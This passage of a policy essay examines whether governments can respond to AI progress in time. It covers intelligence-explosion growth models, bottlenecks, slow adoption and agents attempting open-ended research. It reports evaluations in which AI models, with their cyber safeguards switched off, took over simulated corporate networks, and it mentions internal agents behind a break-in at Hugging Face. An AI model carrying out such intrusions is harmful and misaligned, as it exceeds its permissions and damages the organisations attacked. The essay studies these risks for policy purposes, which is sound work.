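The simplest model of this process has two equations:

*S* = *I*^*r*

d*I*/d*t* = *S*

*I* is total research input and *S* is software efficiency. Research accumulates in proportion to *S*, because AI systems do all of it and more efficient systems do more. Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*. For *r* above 1, the solution is that *I* grows in proportion to (t* − *t*)^(−1/(*r* − 1)), which becomes infinite at a finite time t*. At time *t*, the pace of progress is t*/(t* − *t*) times what it was at the start. If a government's response time is *R*, the progress made before its rule takes effect is

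(*r*/(*r* − 1)) ln(t*/(t* − *R*))

measured as the natural logarithm of the increase in software efficiency.

If *r* = 1.5 and the pace reaches ten times its starting level after 18 months, then t* is 20 months, because the pace reaches that level when nine-tenths of the time to t* has passed. During a 12-month response, the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 3 ln(20/8), or about 2.7, which is a 16-fold increase in efficiency. At the starting pace, the logarithm would rise by 3/20 a month, so the same gain would take about 18 months. During an 18-month response, the logarithm rises by 3 ln(10), or about 6.9, which is a thousandfold increase in efficiency that would take 3.8 years at the starting pace.

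The EU took 39 months to turn its proposed AI Act into law. In this example, a law that took as long to pass would arrive 19 months after t*, when the model no longer describes anything real. Software efficiency can't become infinite, so something must slow the process before t*, but the model can't be used to predict what will slow it or when.

The table compares this with a constant pace and with a pace that doubles at the start and then stays at that level. It shows the progress made before the rule takes effect, measured in years of progress at the starting pace.

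| Response time | Constant pace | Doubled pace | Accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 39 months | 3.3 | 6.5 | No meaningful figure |

If a legislature takes less than about 16 months to respond, AI advances further in that time at a steady doubled pace than at an accelerating one. A legislature that acts within a year would therefore fall less far behind in the early part of an intelligence explosion than under the doubling that METR thinks has probably already happened at Anthropic. But delay matters far more when progress is accelerating. Taking 18 months instead of 12 adds half a year of progress if the pace doesn't increase, and 2.3 years in the accelerating case.

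These figures assume that the public notices the problem on the first day. If it takes six months to notice, a 12-month response ends in month 18, and 3.2 years of progress pass between the first public sign and the rule. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out 13 months after the faster pace began, and a delay that long would leave seven months before t*. But the example starts when AI research is fully automated, which hasn't happened yet, so a government that took today's signs seriously could begin its response before then.

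The model only shows how much AI may change while a government is still responding, and t* is not the time until something irreversible happens. A dangerous capability could appear well before t*, or the extra progress could be harmless.

### Checking the example

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper has a slightly more general model:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) *E*^λ

*A* is software efficiency and *E* is the research workforce, which grows in proportion to *A* once AI does all the research. λ describes how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model *r* is λ/β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months,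 and t* is 19 months. This agrees closely with the worked example, where the first doubling takes 4.1 months and each later one takes 79% as long as the one before.

The value of λ looks too high, though. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that the speed less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), for example, takes λ to be at most 1. With *r* still at 1.4 and the first doubling still at 4.5 months, the pace reaches tenfold after 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and after 44 months if λ is 0.5. In that last case, a law that takes 39 months to pass would arrive before the pace had risen tenfold, but after 6.5 years' worth of progress. So even someone who is sure that *r*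 is above 1 should be much less sure about the 1.5 years.

### Diminishing returns

The estimates of *r* are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields start at 0.38 and 0.73, so progress there might slow down even with fully automated research.

Ho and Whitfill obtained these estimates by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. But a count of language papers leaves out relevant work in other fields. Today's language models, for example, use a technique called residual connections, which owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since 2022. Their growth rates for this measure imply an *r* of about 0.96 if computing power is weighted two-thirds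 and labor one-third.

Chan and colleagues point out another problem with the historical data. Software improved while companies were also using far more computing power every year, and some improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. But *r* may also be higher than those figures suggest, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and because one brilliant AI researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones can't.

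Even a high *r* can't last, because software eventually reaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away these are.

### Computing power for experiments

If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips for their experiments, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how easily research labor can replace computing power, for example by designing better or smaller experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, additional labor eventually achieves almost nothing.

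Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that one can replace the other, and the estimate of σ in their first model is 2.58. Their second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

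The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs when *r* is above 1, as before. An explosion with σ below 1 requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Their data can't settle which model is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio does little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the second result.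 The first result is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to below 1 (0.89) when they calculated computing prices differently.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two, in which σ is exactly 1 and computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input. With a fixed number of chips, only the remaining third of the input can grow, so they divide every estimate of *r* by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

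A bottleneck can also take effect too late to give legislators time. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one standard formula implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, is 0.83. The limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) when labor and computing power start with equal weight, so a σ of 0.5 would allow only a doubling. A σ slightly below 1 therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows a tenfold pace, which a legislature would struggle to keep up with.

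All of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the total supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it could ease the bottleneck within a few years.

Experimental computing power seems to me the strongest objection to the tenfold figure.

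### Data, and tasks that resist automation

The supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028, according to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers have partly got around this by using reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt. AI research is well suited to this method, since an AI system can change some training code and measure whether it runs faster. Biology is less suited to it because experiments take longer to produce results.

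The shortage of data might therefore slow AI's progress in medicine or management without slowing AI research much. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would give governments more time in some areas but not in computer security, where it is easy to check whether an attempt worked and the possible harm is large.

Tasks that AI can't do could also limit how much research speeds up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest can't proceed without it, research can become at most ten times as fast, or three times as fast if they have to do a third. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an explosion is still possible if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough, but they know of no data on which tasks will remain.

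Cunningham and colleagues expect such tasks to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. During a spurt, progress would look just like the start of an explosion, and a government might have to decide what to do before anyone could tell which was happening.

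### Training runs and the length of a cycle

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and AI researchers can't use the new model until it is finished. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues don't know by how much.

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such waiting changes the mathematics. Equations like those above treat feedback as continuous, with every improvement immediately helping produce the next. Real feedback comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are.

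Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system may be able to rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes it good at research.

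Ord instead expects progress to accelerate at first as AI replaces slow human steps, then settle at a steady, much higher rate once the generation time stops shrinking, and finally level off near some ceiling. The table applies such limits to the worked example, again in years of progress at the starting pace. In the second row, AI researchers get a better model only once every three months.

| Version of the example | 12-month response | 18-month response | 39-month response |
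|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.5 | 3.8 | No meaningful figure |
| New model every 3 months | 1.2 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Pace stops rising at 10 times | 1.5 | 3.8 | 21 |
| Pace stops rising at 3 times | 1.5 | 3.0 | 8 |

The figures of 20 and 21 years shouldn't be taken literally, since they would require software to become more than a quadrillion times as efficient, and progress would almost certainly hit some other limit first. But the table shows that removing the infinity does little to help a slow legislature. Ord makes the similar point that if AI merely made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its shape, a decade of progress would happen every year.

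*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a model borrowed from the study of stability. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to an epidemic's. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits growth. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however many AI researchers a company has. As ideas get harder to find, the number can fall below 1 and end the runaway growth.

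### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They multiplied three quantities. The first is how much software efficiency rises with research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort has produced about 1% more efficiency. The second is how much efficiency improves a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 0.065 points for each 1%. The third is how much more productive AI research becomes with each additional point. This has to be at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself, because 0.065 points would then make research about 1% more productive, matching the initial 1% increase in effort.

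Their rough estimate is 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and rising, which would give the loop about three-fifths of the strength it needs. Both the 9% and the 15% threshold are uncertain. The 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people tend to misjudge. The 15% assumes that software efficiency grows threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

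In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill reviewed the reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the estimates of *r* and σ, so the main studies in this debate are less independent than their number suggests.

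Better measurements would help only up to a point. Burtsev shows that a reproduction number slightly above 1 looks like ordinary progress at first, and that a company with a number below 1 can still progress very quickly by hiring more people and buying more chips. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without assuming a particular formula. He suggests that frontier developers might have to report their generation times.

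Inspecting companies one by one could also miss the danger. In Burtsev's model, suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 alone, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's improvements through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.2, which is enough to sustain an explosion, even though neither company could sustain one alone.

### Experiments that take as long as they take

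AI research is mostly digital, but many of the things people hope for or fear from superintelligence are physical, such as new medicines and weapons. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that the time needed for physical experiments limits the speed of progress, and that intelligence can't remove this limit. A brilliant scientist may choose better hypotheses to test, but each test still takes as long as it would for anyone else.

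Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has a simple model of this. A weak researcher deliberately picks a productive hypothesis 10% of the time, a strong one does so 90% of the time, and both otherwise guess at random. If a tenth of all hypotheses are productive, the strong researcher succeeds on 91% of tests and the weak one on 19%, so the strong one is 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds 9 times, the ratio of 90% to 10%. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were 100 times faster.

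The ceiling of 9 follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis. A better scientist might also run many tests at once, learn more from each, or replace some of them with calculations. But Luuk is right that some delays will remain, since even the most intelligent scientist couldn't find out within a week whether a drug prevents relapse over five years.

He accepts that purely digital work largely escapes the limit. The limit would therefore do little to slow the growth of AI capability, but it could slow the use of that capability to develop new physical technology. That would give governments more time to prevent harms that require such technology, but not harms that require only existing knowledge, such as an AI system breaking into a dangerous facility that already exists.

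### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast, because companies train larger models, make them more efficient and run more of them. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, total research effort will grow at closer to AI's rate.

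This could happen suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that human effort starts at 100 and grows 4% a year, while AI effort starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year. The total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year, to 208 in the second, and to more than 1,100 in the third. Someone looking only at the total would see little reason for alarm for most of this period.

MacAskill and Moorhouse convey what such a decade might be like by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite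 different and filled with far more risks".

Human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up along with AI-driven change. If everything sped up equally, people wouldn't notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a fixed schedule, they cite the requirement that the US Food and Drug Administration announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, which may have contributed to the delay in authorizing the first COVID-19 vaccine. AI advisers could help officials understand a problem sooner, but voters and courts would still need time to decide.

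The weakest step in the argument is from cognitive work to technological progress. A thousand times as much thinking doesn't produce a thousand times as many clinical trials, mines or power stations. If a product takes three years of thinking and seven years of testing and building, instant thinking would only cut its development from ten years to seven. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics, and faster in fields such as mathematics and computational biology. Chan and colleagues go further and allow that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

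A century's worth of progress in a decade therefore seems unlikely across all technology, though some digital fields may come close. Legislatures would still struggle to keep up with a smaller acceleration. If technology advanced only three times as fast as before, almost ten years' worth of change would happen during a 39-month legislative process.

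## Does slow adoption give governments time?

AI capabilities have little effect until people use them. If people and organizations take decades to put AI to serious use, governments may have time to respond even to a sharp acceleration in AI research.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy and society too, but over decades, and with people and organizations mostly in control.

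*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods from the development of products, and both from adoption. In slides with the same title for a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides adoption into early use by individuals and the later adaptation of organizations, laws and norms. The evidence differs for each stage, and so do the factors that limit its speed.

| Stage | Example | Usual evidence | What slows it |
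|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps | Models can do things that they can't do reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalized services | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

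A high score in the first stage is weak evidence of progress in the later ones. A language model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades, even though nobody has identified a skill that explains why hospitals still prefer radiologists to AI.

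Adaptation usually takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electricity while they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan thinks slow adoption also slows invention, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This applies less to programming, where a model can practice without customers.

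*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many decisions come between development and deployment, and each gives a hospital, an insurer or a regulator a chance to refuse or set conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments can worry less about how fast capability grows and concentrate on how people use AI. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power, such as licensing rules for medical AI, lie outside the technology.

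If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, *T* (the time until something irreversible happens) is long for most problems, and a slow legislature can still keep control. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, their view implies that new safety laws against catastrophic harm would be premature because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. But slow adoption is a reason to wait only if the danger grows with the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

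### The position in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and the best models to remain widely available. They still think that how quickly people and organizations change will limit how quickly society changes.

Their view of what governments need to do has moved further. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, but the new one calls for "dramatic institutional change". It describes existing institutions as a source of stability but says they need serious reform, and it calls resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they barely discussed AI self-improvement because it wouldn't overcome the outside limits, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their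 research agenda.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and includes some of the AI industry's fiercest critics as well as many of its chief executives. The other treats today's professions and procedures as fixed and wants technology to fit them. The main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Many people end their analysis there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulations or better regulation could make the trials faster.

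Every reform that lets a hospital or ministry adopt AI faster also leaves regulators less time to notice mistakes. A government can speed up adoption and still protect political control if it removes delays selectively, for example by speeding up drug trials while keeping human review of prison sentences. But then the time regulators have depends partly on political choices, and competition can push those choices towards speed, as it did when the Pentagon asked for new models within 30 days of their release.

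### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

Governments may gain time even before adoption begins if AI research itself has stubborn bottlenecks. Most tests of AI's research ability set a fixed target, such as making a training script run faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

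One question was about the personalities that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resemble its training data. A separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. Each agent had $3,000 in model credit, more credit for experiments, access to the open web and five days to work. The researchers added a sixth day because the agents, reviewing their own drafts, still rated them as weak rejects.

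The authors rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave the paper on personalities 2 out of 6. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other paper 1 out of 6. Nguyen complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success, then concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers found the papers very hard to read.

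The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Nine of the eleven who answered expected this, which was too pessimistic. The collaborators were more accurate about the papers, giving a median chance of only 30% that reviewers would rate one a weak accept or higher.

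The agents lacked judgment. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and seldom questioned the basic design. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model produced almost all the same failures.

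Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that their known position in the debate could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and published most of the records. Developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to repeat the test with better ones. The agents' weakness may also be easier to fix than it looks, because developers could train agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers if those reviewers can tell good research from bad. The experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

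The result is compatible with Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research in August with only high-level supervision, since supervisors can supply the judgment that the agents lacked. It suggests that in mid-2026 some of the work still needed people, so the fully automated feedback loop had not begun. It doesn't rule out the loop beginning soon, or AI research speeding up a lot before then. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where a computer can check success, as in making AI systems more efficient. They don't think this will lead to an explosion, but efficiency drives the feedback in the standard models of an explosion, so their concession matters more than they suggest.

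### A billion users and ordinary productivity growth

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is about the average growth since the 1940s. These figures are compatible in Narayanan's scheme, because a count of users measures early adoption and output per hour reflects adaptation.

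Neither figure measures how deeply people use AI, since someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which a majority of US doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

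They also reject the popular comparison between ChatGPT's early growth and Facebook's, because a chatbot is useful on the first day, whereas a social network is of little use until a person's friends have joined. And ChatGPT's first two months were too short for anyone to have reorganized their work around it.

A count of users can mislead in the other direction too, because one customer may run thousands of agents.

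Output per hour is hard to interpret because nobody knows what it would have been without AI. Narayanan's slides include an older estimate that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting productivity gain at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people get about 25% more done in the hours they use it. If AI use has since risen to 10% of working hours, with the same benefit per hour, output per hour is now 2.5% higher than it would have been without AI. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT's release, and US productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

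Large changes in small groups also barely move the national average. If 10,000 AI researchers each did the work of ten, they would add the equivalent of 90,000 people to a US workforce of roughly 160 million, an increase of less than 0.1%. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin without visibly affecting productivity statistics.

Political control also depends on what people let AI decide, which neither figure measures. Measuring this would require asking who makes the final decision and how often a person overrules the machine. The 2026 figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the US economy, but they show little about how much authority it has.

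### Effects that need few users

The main objection to relying on slow adoption is that some of AI's effects don't depend on adoption by the wider economy. AI research inside frontier developers is the clearest case. The same company invents the method, builds the tool and adopts it, and its staff need little persuading that AI is useful. Chan and colleagues add that developers know their own work better than anyone else does and have a strong competitive reason to automate it. Most of the outside decision-makers who could slow AI adoption in a hospital have no counterpart at an AI developer.

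Governments may not even hear about it when companies use AI to develop new AI. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised how GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. The 81-page safety document for the new models didn't mention this.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, so it didn't depend on customers adopting them.

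Hacking is the other strong case, since one attacker with one capable model can do harm. The AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. Taking over one of these, "The Last Ones", involves 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which adds that such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

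The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First reported success | April 2026 | December 2026 |
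| Defenses | Weak | Hardened |
| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| Security staff fighting back | No | No |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute that built the test network had spent five months on it and expected it to last much longer. If a test takes five months to build and the first models to pass it do so immediately, officials will struggle even to measure how capable the next models are.

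The test shows what the models can do under favorable conditions, but it doesn't establish that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-guarded bank. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. Nobody was watching the network, whereas a real company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off.

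Even so, the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra came only seven months after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. If a law prompted by the April result took 23 months, as California's did, it would take effect in March 2028. But a government institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the result within three weeks, so governments can notice a problem quickly, as they did here. Hacking is also already a crime, and governments' main difficulty is enforcing that law against attackers who are numerous, cheap to equip and often abroad.

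Publicly releasing model weights could spread these abilities further. The AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models trailed the best ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in a later comparison. It cautions that they may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability. If they catch up as quickly as before, safeguards on the best commercial models will delay that spread by only months, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model on their own computer.

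### What slow adoption does to defenders

Defenders use AI too, and for much of 2026 they seemed to be ahead. In September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, and officials still saw no comparable rise in attacks. In October, the Linux project, whose operating system runs most of the internet's servers, fixed more than a thousand security flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, cites this as an example of AI letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

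Attackers adopted new AI hacking tools within months. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, so ordinary precautions still worked for organizations that took them.

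David Chismon, a senior official at the center, explained in September why defenders can't do the same (summarized in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but there is often no way to tell whether a defender's AI has made a network safer. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the defender's own business, so a person has to weigh each repair and take responsibility for it. Chismon expects automated defense to take time and research, and advises organizations not to wait for it.

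Responsible organizations adopt AI slowly because they have customers, boards and safety rules. Criminals have fewer such constraints. Slow adoption can therefore leave a society more exposed, because defenses have to spread through thousands of organizations while an attack needs only a few skilled users. This account of adoption is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but its conclusion is less comforting. A government that wanted more time against AI-assisted hacking would have to make hospitals and water companies adopt defensive tools faster.

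The need for physical trials, materials and factories is a stronger source of delay. Regulators can inspect each of these, so a government that fails to notice a dangerous design can still find the factory producing it. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view wherever the danger comes from large-scale production.

Slow adoption helps governments less when the defense depends on factories and the attack doesn't. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Slow production therefore works against the government once a virus is released. The best chance to stop the attack may come earlier, when a terrorist still needs a laboratory and practical skill to make the virus.

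### Which changes leave time?

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on work, medicine and most of the economy. Years after AI passed demanding professional exams, US productivity growth is ordinary and hospitals still train radiologists. One occupation could suffer a sudden wave of layoffs, but workers, customers and regulators can see these changes happening, and governments can correct most mistakes afterwards. Taking four or five years to respond would be painful in some cases but would seldom end political control.

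On hacking, the evidence favors those who doubt that slow adoption gives governments time. AI's hacking ability improved faster than any legislature acts, and attackers began using AI on a noticeable scale within months. The harm so far has been mostly repairable, since a company can rebuild its network, even if it can't get stolen data back. The fast rise in attacks shows that governments can't count on slow adoption for protection, but it hasn't made them lose control of AI.

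The evidence on AI research inside developers is more mixed. This research needs no outside customers, and METR found that Anthropic's progress has probably doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only adoption matters. But the two rejected papers suggest that AI still needed people for something essential in mid-2026. How much time governments have depends on how soon AI can supply it, and that test used older models, so it is a weak guide to 2027.

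Decisions inside governments and companies are harder to assess than any of these. An office can let AI make decisions by changing a procedure, without building anything or telling anyone, and the change may take anywhere from an afternoon to several years. User counts and productivity statistics don't measure how often officials approve an AI's recommendation without reading the file.

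## Could human control last for decades?

A government can pass good AI rules in time with one brief majority, perhaps just after a scandal, but keeping them in force for thirty years is harder. In the United States, the rules would have to survive seven or eight presidential elections, constant lobbying, unfavorable court rulings and the government's own growing reliance on the systems it regulates.

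### How long do rules last?

President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda he rescinded that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), so nobody had to debate AI separately.

But the Republican platform had promised this repeal, and Trump had won the election. Political control includes the ability to reverse earlier decisions, so ending one rule doesn't mean control has failed. Control fails if something irreversible happens while no rule is in force, or if people lose the ability to make a new one.

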